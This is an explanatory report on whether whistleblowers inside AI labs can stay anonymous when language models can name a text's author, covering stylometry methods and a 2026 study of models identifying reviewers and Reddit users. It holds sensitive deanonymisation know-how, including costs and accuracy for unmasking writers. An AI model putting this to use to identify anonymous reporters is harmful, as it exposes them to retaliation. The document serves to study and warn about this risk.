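# Can whistleblowers inside AI labs stay anonymous when AI can identify writers?

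## What does anonymity mean for someone reporting from inside an AI lab?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their own employer, to a person or body that could act on it. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier labs, insiders have reported shortened safety tests, chatbot rules that allowed romantic talk with children, and models they think are too dangerous to release. Many of these people never gave their names publicly. Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in *AI employees sound alarm*, a November report for the news site Axios that said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely.

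The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises insiders at AI companies. Its case list, *Anonymous Sources*, records 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. These 30 cases outnumber all the named cases AIWI had documented across nearly a decade. The list relies on public material, so it misses every report that stayed inside a company.

Leaving a name off a text hides less than it used to. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models a single text and simply asked who wrote it. Without web access, a list of suspects or other writing samples, the models could often name the writer, at least if the writer had published a good deal online. How much this matters to a lab employee depends on what kind of anonymity they have and who is looking for them.

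### Anonymous, confidential, pseudonymous

Mara is a hypothetical engineer at a lab with 800 employees. She learns that managers cut a safety test from ten days to three before a launch, and she writes 600 words about it.

If Mara sends the text through a web form that asks for no name, her report is anonymous, meaning that the recipient does not know who she is. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out a drawback, which is that the recipient usually cannot come back to her with questions. If she signs the text and the recipient must not pass her name on without her consent, the report is confidential. Even so, Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that, as more people learn of a report, what it discloses may lead them back to the reporter. If she posts the text online as "tidewater" and posts again under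 that name next month, she has a pseudonymous account. Readers don't know who she is, but they know that one person wrote both posts.

Most people whom newspapers call "anonymous sources" have told the reporter who they are, so in the terms used here their reports are confidential rather than anonymous.

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), a standard computer science glossary, gives a more exact definition. A person is anonymous to an attacker if the attacker cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people. "Attacker" means anyone trying to identify the person, and they may be acting legally. For authorship, the set is the candidate pool, the people the attacker considers as possible authors. The pool differs from one attacker to the next. To a newspaper reader, Mara is one of 800 employees, but her manager may know that only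 six people had heard about the shortened test.

Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that an attacker forgets nothing, so the pool can shrink but never grow. They add that a bigger pool doesn't protect the "likely suspects" in it. If Mara argued against the three-day test in a meeting, the other 799 employees protect her very little. Their model mostly leaves out the wording of messages, and only a footnote mentions that style, pet phrases and repeated grammatical errors can link messages to each other.

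### Four routes out

Mara's nearest option is to report internally, through a manager, a hotline, a web form or the board. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers staff its existing reporting channels "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". Whoever runs the channel reads the report first. An investigation may then bring in personnel staff, lawyers and quite possibly the managers Mara is complaining about. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reported that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Mara's report may be a few hundred words, plus some answers to follow-up questions, but it goes to the one organisation that also stores years of her everyday writing.

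She could instead write to a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a designated government body as one possible recipient of disclosures, possibly anonymous, from AI developers' staff. The best-known American model is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, according to Beri and Baker (2026) in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, and critics put the team that sifts them at only 30 to 50 people. A vague tip probably doesn't get far among so many. Transparency International notes that some organisations urge anonymous reporters to include as much detail as possible, since nobody can ask them for more later. But the date of the meeting and the name of the test, which make Mara's report usable, also reduce the number of people who could have written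 it. Of the four routes, this one seems likely to produce the longest single document. Investigators will read it, perhaps other agencies too, and the company's lawyers may see parts of it if the agency brings a case. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. If Mara uses a lawyer, the lawyer knows her name but the agency doesn't, and the lawyer can write the tip in their own words.

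A journalist is the third possible recipient. A story can include very little of a source's own wording. Mills quotes one unnamed researcher for about fifty words and paraphrases nearly everything else that insiders told her publication. The journalist has much more than that in messages, call notes and sometimes documents, and an editor may see some of it. Once the story is published, anyone can read it, including the employer. In AIWI's 16 safety cases, the number of insiders behind a story ranged from one to more than 30, and a quotation from one of thirty people is much harder to trace to its source. Several of those insiders passed on internal documents. These don't carry the source's style, but an access log may show who opened them and when.

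Posting under a pseudonym is different because Mara publishes her words herself. Anyone can read and copy them, and no editor trims her sentences. Her posts also accumulate. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that continued use of one pseudonym lets its holder build a reputation, but that anonymity is stronger the less often a person uses the same one. A critic whom people take seriously has usually posted a lot. For scale, the Reddit users whom Desai and colleagues counted as active had each written more than 500 posts in a year.

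People often take these routes one after another. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last report externally. AIWI found a similar order in its six named cases from AI and technology companies. This order can make it harder to stay anonymous, because someone who signs an internal complaint in March is a likely suspect when an unsigned story appears in June.

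### Who might be looking

Four kinds of searcher come up again and again, and they start from very different places.

| Searcher | Candidate pool | What they hold besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The staff list, or the few who knew the facts | Work messages, email, documents, access logs |
| Colleague | A handful of people they already suspect | Memory of meetings and of how people write |
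| Company criticised, if it is not the employer | Former staff, contractors, partners' staff | Old files, lawyers, the power to go to court |
| Curious outsider | None | Public writing and a language model |

The employer is best placed to identify a whistleblower. AIWI lists a case in which OpenAI's security team searched internal messages, email and documents to find out who had access to leaked information.

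A colleague has less material to work with, but their guesses about who wrote something are sometimes right, and a language model makes them more accurate. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test of identifying who wrote scientific papers, with the names removed, from a short list of experts in the same field. Human researchers picked the right author 11% of the time, while language models did so 42% of the time under the same conditions. A complaint may reveal less than a paper about its writer's research interests, or more about their job, but the test is similar to the situation of a team leader who reads an unsigned post and thinks of five people who might have written it.

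The company a whistleblower criticises is often their employer, but some whistleblowers have left the company or work for a contractor. The company may then have only old samples of their writing, though it can still seek documents through the courts. AIWI reports that in 2025 OpenAI sent more than seven nonprofits broad subpoenas (legal demands for documents), which asked about their funding, among other things.

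A curious outsider has no candidate pool, so their search is open-world. Until recently, this was by far the weakest of the four positions, and it is the one Desai and colleagues tested.

### How good is a search?

Claims about unmasking often cite a single percentage, and readers can easily mistake what it measures. Suppose that 20 of the 800 people at Mara's lab each posted one unsigned criticism last year, and that somebody runs all 20 posts through a language model. The model names an author for 12 of the posts, nine of them correctly, and gives no name for the other eight.

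Precision is the share of the search's answers that are correct, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall is the share of findable authors whom the search correctly names, here 9 out of 20, or 45%. The false-flag rate is the share of non-authors whom the search marks as a text's likely author. If the three wrong names belong to employees who posted nothing, the rate is 3 out of 780, or about 0.4%.

For Mara, recall is roughly the chance of being found, while precision is how far her employer can trust the name a search produces. A searcher can usually raise precision by discarding unsure answers, but this lowers recall. When Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task, put its confidence at 25% or more, it had the right author 87% of the time, which is a measure of precision. The same model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews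 from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which is closer to a measure of recall.

The false-flag rate is the easiest of the three to underestimate. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of people, and one of 800 employees wrote the memo. Even if the test catches her, it also flags about eight innocent colleagues. Unless the employer is careful enough to check all nine against the access log, it might simply pick the name it finds most plausible.

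### Why lab staff want it

The most obvious reason to want anonymity is retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for making a report. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the episode damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because some facts are unknown. Only 13% had sought anonymity. The cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, and people who stay hidden rarely become famous, so I would not conclude from that figure that few whistleblowers care about anonymity.

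AI researchers also have few frontier employers to choose from, and Beri and Baker describe the field as relatively tight-knit, so a reputation for causing trouble can make it harder to get hired elsewhere. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked.

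Employees may also risk losing their equity, the company shares that make up much of many lab employees' wealth. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth at the time, when he left OpenAI and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Curi (2026), however, in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, who criticise their employers openly because the labs can hardly replace them. The labs' tolerance has limits even so, as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 showed, and an engineer like Mara has far less leverage than these researchers.

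Confidentiality agreements narrow the choice further. Current and former lab employees, some of them unnamed, wrote in the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. Cutting a safety test from ten days to three may not be illegal, and if it isn't, Mara's best protection may be that nobody knows she wrote the memo.

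## How can a writer be recognised from the text alone?

A whistleblower can leave her name off a memo more easily than she can hide her writing habits. Some writers prefer "since" to "because", for example, and few people notice which they use. In a 2012 blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that a choice between two such words typically gives less than one bit of information about the author. One bit is enough to halve the pool of candidates. Singling out one of 800 employees takes just under ten bits, and singling out one of 100,000 bloggers takes about 17. Identifying a writer therefore takes many such habits, though a few dozen might be enough.

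Stylometry means measuring writing habits to tell authors apart. Authorship attribution means naming who wrote a text, based on its style, its content or both.

### Counting small words

In *Authorship Attribution*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon describe the simplest version of the problem: a few candidates, plenty of known writing by each, and an unsigned text of reasonable length. The Federalist Papers fit this description well. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these 77 newspaper essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the essays.

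In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers by counting words. Sentence length didn't help, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace called words like "war" "dangerous" because how often a writer uses them depends on the subject. Function words, meaning articles, prepositions and conjunctions, worked better because every text needs them, whatever it is about. The best single marker was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

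Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". At Hamilton's rate, the word would appear about six times on average. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, that it never appears. At Madison's rate, that probability is about 72%. The word's absence is therefore roughly 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay as if Hamilton did.

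Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from 30 words in this way. They also used a more cautious formula, which allows a writer's rate to vary from one essay to the next. Even after they lowered the odds to allow for various approximations, the odds favoured Madison on all 12 essays, by 80 to 1 on one and by at least 800 to 1 on the rest. To their surprise, the most common function words were the most useful for telling the writers apart.

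The method needs long texts. In a memo of 600 words, like Mara's, a missing "upon" would favour Madison by only about 5.5 to 1, because even Hamilton would quite often write 600 words without it. The method also took a lot of labour and a lot of writing whose author was already known. Mosteller and Wallace had 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, and they thanked more than 30 people for help with programming, calculation and other work.

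### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler measure, which he called Delta. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes how he demonstrated it using the 150 most frequent words in verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration.

To calculate Delta, one first lists the most frequent words in the whole collection and works out how often each text uses them. The next step is to standardise these frequencies. For each word, one subtracts the collection's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the texts differ in their use of that word. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 1.0 for "the" means that a text uses "the" one standard deviation more often than the average text does. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

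$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(\text{disputed text}) - z_i(\text{candidate})\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of words on the list. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. Suppose the list has only three words:

| Word | Disputed text | Candidate A | Difference from A | Candidate B | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
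| to | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Delta (mean)** | | | **0.23** | | **0.97** |

Candidate A is much closer, although anyone who looked only at "but" would have picked B.

Standardising matters because "the" is so common that differences in its use would otherwise outweigh differences in rarer words. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, showed that without this step, words ranked below about 100th on the list hardly affect the result. They tested Delta on 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages, and one variant sorted most of the novels correctly by author.

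Delta needs no model of how word counts behave and no team of assistants. Stein and Argamon report in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that another researcher built it into a spreadsheet. The website Programming Historian has a free lesson that applies such methods to the Federalist Papers. But a novel is more than a hundred times as long as Mara's memo, and Stein and Argamon also warn that Delta should be used only to compare documents of the same well-defined type.

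A person's style can shift with the kind of text, which seriously limits attribution in an office, where the known samples may be chat messages and the unsigned text a formal complaint. *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reviews the evidence on how much style shifts. In one study of function words, texts of the same genre clustered together regardless of who had written them. In another, a standard method trained on literary Chinese did no better than chance on vernacular Chinese. The device may also matter. Wang cites an estimate by Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) that tweets typed on phones differ from one another in style about 1.4 times as much as tweets typed on desktop computers. However, when eight Dutch students with similar schooling each wrote nine short pieces on set topics, researchers could tell any two of the students apart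 more than 80% of the time, even on topics that were new to the method.

### Classifiers and 100,000 blogs

Short texts contain few words to count, so researchers looked for smaller units. A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. The phrase "test was" contains the four-grams "test", "est ", "st w", "t wa" and " was". Mara's 600-word memo has more than 3,000 of these. They pick up spellings, word endings and punctuation that a list of function words misses, though they overlap and so aren't 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. Wang recounts that in 2013 analysts compared the four-grams and most common words of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, with those of J. K. Rowling's books. Rowling then confirmed that she had written it.

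Researchers also replaced simple distances with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. Each text becomes a point in a space with one dimension for every feature measured. For each author in the pool, the program looks for the boundary that best separates that author's points from everyone else's. It then attributes an unsigned text to the author on whose side of the boundary the text falls most clearly. Delta counts every word on its list about equally, whereas a classifier gives more weight to the features that distinguish the authors in the pool.

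Wang illustrates this with an imaginary employer who wants to know which of 17 people wrote an anonymous review of the company. A standard classifier compared only the frequencies of function words, using about 6,500 words of earlier writing from each person. It ranked the right person first, but with a probability of only 18%, against 6% for a random guess. An employer would be unwise to fire anyone on that basis, but might well use the result to choose whose access log to read first.

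Until 2000, stylometry was used mostly by historians, literary scholars and, from the 1990s, the courts. That year Rao and Rohatgi warned a computer security conference that it could also unmask internet users. They took 68 people who had each posted at least 5,000 words, split each person's writing in half, and measured how similar the halves were. For 40 of the 68, the closest match was the other half of the same person's writing.

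In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) increased the number of candidate authors from hundreds to 100,000. They removed three posts from one blog in a large collection, treated them as anonymous, and used a program to identify which blog they came from. The program learned from about 20 other posts per author. It turned each post into roughly 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of capitalised words, the number of words that occur only once, and measures of grammatical patterns in sentences.

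The program's first guess was right in over 20% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 for a random guess. In about 35% of cases, the author was among its top 20 guesses, which is useful to anyone who can check a shortlist by other means. When the program could decline to answer, over 80% of the answers it gave were right, up from 20%, but it correctly named only about 10% of authors. With 40 to 50 known posts per author, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%.

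Accuracy fell to about 12% when the unsigned writing came from a different blog by the same person. This is the more realistic test for Mara, whose signed writing is probably not about shortened safety tests. Still, 12% accuracy among 100,000 candidates showed that writers can no longer rely on a large crowd to hide them. The work took specialists more than two years, and repeating it would have required the labelled posts, the computing power and a good knowledge of machine learning.

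### Authorship embeddings

In the methods so far, a person chooses which features of a text to measure. With an authorship embedding, a neural network learns most of those features itself. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for texts by the same author and different lists for texts by different authors. *Learning Stylometric Representations for Authorship Analysis* (2016) was an early attempt to learn features of style instead of picking them by hand.

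A network that has already learned from the writing of thousands of strangers can compare new people's texts without further training. Its main advantage is that a searcher may need only a few samples from each suspect, whereas a classifier needs enough of each suspect's writing to learn what sets that suspect apart. Training the network still takes expertise and computing power, but one group can do it once and share the result.

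Such training can easily go wrong because people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so a network can learn to match subjects and ignore style. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), whose work Wang describes, masked the content words before training to prevent this. Their system could still distinguish more than 64,000 Amazon users, with an F1 score of about 0.79. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The score comes from a series of yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't mean that 79% of the time the system picked the right user out of 64,000.

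General-purpose embeddings, which programmers use to find documents with similar meanings, do much worse. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used them to decide whether news articles were by a particular journalist. Half of the articles were, and the F1 score was 0.50, about the same as random guessing.

Language models can also measure style without embeddings. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch for each of eight authors, using only that author's books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth Oz book. But the method needs whole books for training, and few lab employees have written any.

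### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to give a large language model the text and ask who wrote it. Until recently this worked badly. Zhang and Zhang gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, five articles known to be by a particular journalist. When they asked it only to compare the writing, it scored 0.50. When they added measurements from traditional stylometry, such as average sentence length and the share of words used only once, the score rose to 0.62. They also asked the model to list 20 possible authors for an unsigned article, allowing it to use its memory and a web search. The real author was on the list 1.2% of the time.

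The models that Desai and colleagues tested in late 2026 do far better with the text alone, and the searcher doesn't have to train a model or write code. The AI company has already trained the model on a large part of the public internet, and the model retained something of how particular people write and what they write about. The method therefore rarely works on people who don't appear in that training data. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

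Longer texts are still easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of about 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though there were only about 30 stories in each group. The cost is trivial. For a similar task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents to use GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, checking the 20 unsigned posts from Mara's lab would cost about 54 cents.

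### Style cues and content cues

A style cue is a habit that a writer would keep when changing subject, such as Mara's spelling, her punctuation, or her tendency to start sentences with "But". A content cue is part of what the text says, such as its topics, the opinions it expresses, the expertise it shows, or the earlier work it refers to. If the memo explains a subtle statistical flaw in the three-day test, that explanation is a content cue, and at a lab where five people understand the flaw, it does far more to identify Mara than her punctuation does.

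Early researchers tried to keep content out of their analysis. Mosteller and Wallace worried that an essay about the army would be attributed to whoever had written more about armies. Narayanan and colleagues wanted to show that style alone was enough, so they removed signatures, and the only words they counted were function words. That made sense for research, but someone trying to find Mara has no reason to ignore content. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018), a survey, describes an earlier study of 10,000 bloggers that used style and content together, and Narayanan expected real searchers to add clues such as topic and location.

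A language model uses both a writer's favourite subjects and their favourite phrasings without any special instruction, because both help it predict the next word of a text. It learns to do this during training, which doesn't separate the two. Desai and colleagues give the example of a public peer review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, whose writer Fable 5.2 correctly named. The reviewer called themselves "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist's view of how income relates to happiness over the long run. According to the model's explanation, this left only a few specialists, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of them.

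A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so experiments that vary the text are better evidence. Of 1,559 public peer reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and 17% of the others. A complaint from inside a lab is unlikely to include a list of references, but a phrase like "as I argued in the May meeting" would help someone trying to identify the writer just as much.

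Desai and colleagues tested whether a paper's topic is enough to identify who wrote it. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, without asking who had written the paper. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. With the full text and the usual question about authorship, it reached 76%. Desai and colleagues conclude that the topic isn't enough to name a paper's authors. This seems right, but the rise from 53% to 76% can't be credited to style alone, because the full text also contains more arguments, methods and references. Across their tests of scientific peer reviews, explanations for correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier work, while those for wrong answers tended to mention layout and structure. In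 expert writing, at least, much of what identifies the writer is probably the content.

### Attribution and verification

Attribution means working out who wrote a text, while verification means checking whether the same person wrote two texts. Mara's employer is using attribution if it compares her memo with the writing of all 800 employees to find the best match, and verification if her manager already suspects her and compares the memo only with her emails. Verification doesn't require a name, so it can also connect two pseudonymous accounts.

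In the Delta example, candidate A was the best match at 0.23, but A would still be the best match if neither candidate had written the disputed text. This kind of attribution assumes a closed set, meaning that the real author is one of the candidates. In an open set the author may be missing, so a sound method must be able to return "none of these". Verification always needs a threshold. To judge whether 0.23 is close enough, an analyst has to know how far apart two texts by the same person usually are, and how often texts by different people are that close.

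*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) made verification deliberately hard. It paired *Guardian* articles so that two by the same author were always on different topics, while two by different authors were always on the same topic. A model that relied on content would therefore get the answers backwards. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, recognised about half of the same-author pairs. Its precision was 90% when three quarters of the pairs had the same author, 74% when half did, and 46% when a quarter did. Precision fell mainly because there were more different-author pairs for the model to get wrong.

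A search through a whole company involves far more wrong candidates for each right one than any of these tests. In the last test, GPT-4-turbo wrongly matched about a fifth of the different-author pairs. At that rate, comparing the memo with the writing of each of 800 employees would produce about 160 false matches, though current models would probably make fewer. To avoid this, the employer could rank all 800 by how closely their writing matches the memo and look only at the top name. But if the memo came from a contractor who isn't on the staff list, that name will belong to an employee who had nothing to do with it.

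## How accurately can AI name the author of a single text?

The program that Narayanan and colleagues built in 2012 had to be trained on about 20 labelled posts by each blogger before it could name anyone. In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested language models without giving them writing samples, a list of candidates or web access, so the models could draw only on what they had retained from training. The researchers gave each model one text and asked it to name the author as precisely as possible, even if it was unsure. They also asked it to quote the passages that pointed to a particular person, explain which clues were decisive, and give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

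The test covered 18,677 texts: peer reviews from one large conference, private peer reviews, published peer reviews, research papers, fiction and Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues first removed bylines, reviewers' names and similar giveaways, but left in references to the writer's own earlier work. For a review or a story, the model had to give the writer's name. For a paper, naming any co-author counted as correct, and for a Reddit comment, only the exact username did.

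### Anonymous peer reviews

Researchers write peer reviews to help a journal or conference decide which papers to accept. In many fields, researchers never learn who reviewed their papers, which may protect a reviewer who rejects a powerful colleague's work. Of the six kinds of text, peer reviews are probably the closest to a complaint from inside a lab, because their writers are technical people who criticise others' work and expect to stay anonymous.

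The largest set consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Nobody had ever published these reviews or their writers' names. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had access because he had helped run the conference. He had approval from his university's ethics board, ran this part of the test alone, and sent the AI companies only the text of each review.

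The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person or account.

| Model | ICML 2020 reviews | Private reviews | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 55.5% | 56.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48.8% | 41.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 37.7% | 40.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 22.3% | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 5.4% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

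For the ICML reviews, a name counted as correct even if the model shortened the first name or left out a middle name. With strict matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.2%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only model in the table that people can download and run on their own computers. It scored low, but Desai and colleagues didn't try this task on stronger downloadable models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a searcher may not need to go through one of the big AI companies. In any case, the companies' models rarely refused to answer.

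The private reviews are 398 texts that six researchers, four of them co-authors of the study, wrote for other conferences and workshops between 2015 and 2026. Fable 5.2's score is almost the same as on the ICML reviews, but a score based on only six writers depends heavily on who they are. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior people in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23% of theirs. A third of the texts were meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries in which a senior reviewer weighs up the other reviews of a paper. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 31% of these, compared with 68% of the ordinary reviews. The ICML result is much stronger evidence because it covers thousands of people who didn't volunteer their texts.

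Results were more mixed for reviews from other sciences. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of the reviews from the Nature family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts. Across all 47 journals in the set, many of whose reviewers are less well known, it named the reviewer for 39%. That figure leaves out 770 reviews, about half the set, that a detector classed as AI-generated. The models named the right person for only 1% to 4% of those.

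### Reddit comments

The Reddit set has 1,258 comments from 32 communities, and each comment has at least 200 words of the user's own text. Desai and colleagues excluded comments that contained the username, promoted the user's own work or linked to a personal page. Fable 5.2 still gave the exact username for 31% of the comments in the set.

This average hides a very wide range. The score depends on how much the user had posted in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026:

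| Posts and comments in that community | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The busiest users also supplied more of the comments, which raises the overall figure. If every user counts equally, Fable 5.2's average falls from 31% to 24%. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. A correct answer in this test is only a username, so it may connect a new comment to an account whose owner is still unknown.

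Accuracy also varied widely between communities. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum for the programming language C++ and 50% in one about programming language design, but only 13% in a forum where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because doing so makes models better at coding. If they are right, software engineers who discuss their work online are easier to recognise than people who write just as much about something else.

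### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model could name an author from memory if its training data included the same text with the name attached, a problem researchers call contamination. The ICML and private reviews largely avoid this because nobody had published the reviewers' names.

Desai and colleagues used dates to make sure that the model hadn't been trained on the public texts. AI companies usually state a knowledge cutoff, after which a model's main training data ends, but later stages of training can include newer text. Only texts that appeared after the model's release are therefore certain to be new to it. All the public texts date from after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The model still named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author of 43% of the papers that the detector didn't class as AI-generated.

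Fable 5.2's scores on public texts are, in principle, slightly less reliable than Opus 5.5's because it came out in November, about ten days after the collection of those texts ended, although its knowledge cutoff is in June. But Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all did better on the unpublished reviews than on the public Reddit comments and stories, and contamination would have produced the opposite pattern.

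The model may also get the author's name from the account of the person asking. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account owner's email address when it identified the owner as the author of a text. After that, Desai and colleagues sent nearly all the texts through programming interfaces, which don't pass on personal details. People who paste their own drafts into a chat app usually don't take this precaution.

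### How well the model knows the writer

These checks rule out that the models had memorized the test texts, but the models may still have been trained on a great deal of other writing by the same people, and recognition seems to depend on this. Desai and colleagues can't inspect the companies' training data, so they asked each model to rate how familiar it was with a name or username, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). They asked twice, without showing the model any text, and averaged the ratings.

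The ratings predicted success very well. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it had rated 3. For fiction, Opus 5.5 named the writer for 40 of 71 stories by people it had rated 1.5 or higher, and for one of 135 stories by everyone else.

A writer's output predicts identification less well than the familiarity rating does. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time but is the more active one only about 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers, the numbers of papers and citations correlated only weakly with Fable 5.2's success at naming them (0.13 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A better predictor, at 0.31, was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of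 a major machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. A model may therefore recognise a researcher who has written only a few papers.

A low rating doesn't mean a writer is safe either. More than half of the Reddit comments that Argon identified correctly came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. Stevens (2026), who claims to be one of the most minor writers on the internet, reports similarly in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude answered that it had no information about the name, but reliably produced it when given a sample of the writing.

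### Length, effort and topic

Longer texts are easier to attribute, as the story results in the previous section showed. The longer stories may have come from better-known authors, though, which would exaggerate the effect of length. Mara's memo is short, at 600 words, but the Reddit results show that a few hundred words can be enough if the model has been exposed to a lot of the writer's other work.

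Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Desai and colleagues varied it on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Raising the effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased accuracy only from 88% to 89% for accounts that Fable 5.2 knew very well. Accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for accounts that it knew a little, although there were only 19 of these, and from zero to 8% for unfamiliar accounts. A searcher who pays for more computation can therefore identify some people with a modest online presence whom a quick query would miss.

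The effort setting also makes the models harder to compare. In the main tests, Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, which are Anthropic's defaults. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many Reddit users, but some of that gain may come from the extra effort.

The third influence is the topic. As the previous section showed, Opus 5.5 could name one of a paper's authors for 12% of papers from topic keywords alone, and for 76% from the full text. A similar test on published reviews is more relevant to whistleblowing, because a reviewer, like someone making a complaint, writes about other people's work. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself.

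Many people could have reviewed each paper, so knowing its subject barely helped identify the reviewer, and nearly all the useful evidence was in the review itself. The same is probably true for an outsider who reads Mara's memo about a shortened safety test, since any of hundreds of employees might have objected to it. Her manager knows that only six people had heard about the test, but that information isn't in the public text a model is trained on.

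### How far can a searcher trust the name?

Even when a model is right only 31% of the time, its stated confidence lets a searcher separate most of the right answers from the wrong ones. On the public texts taken together, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

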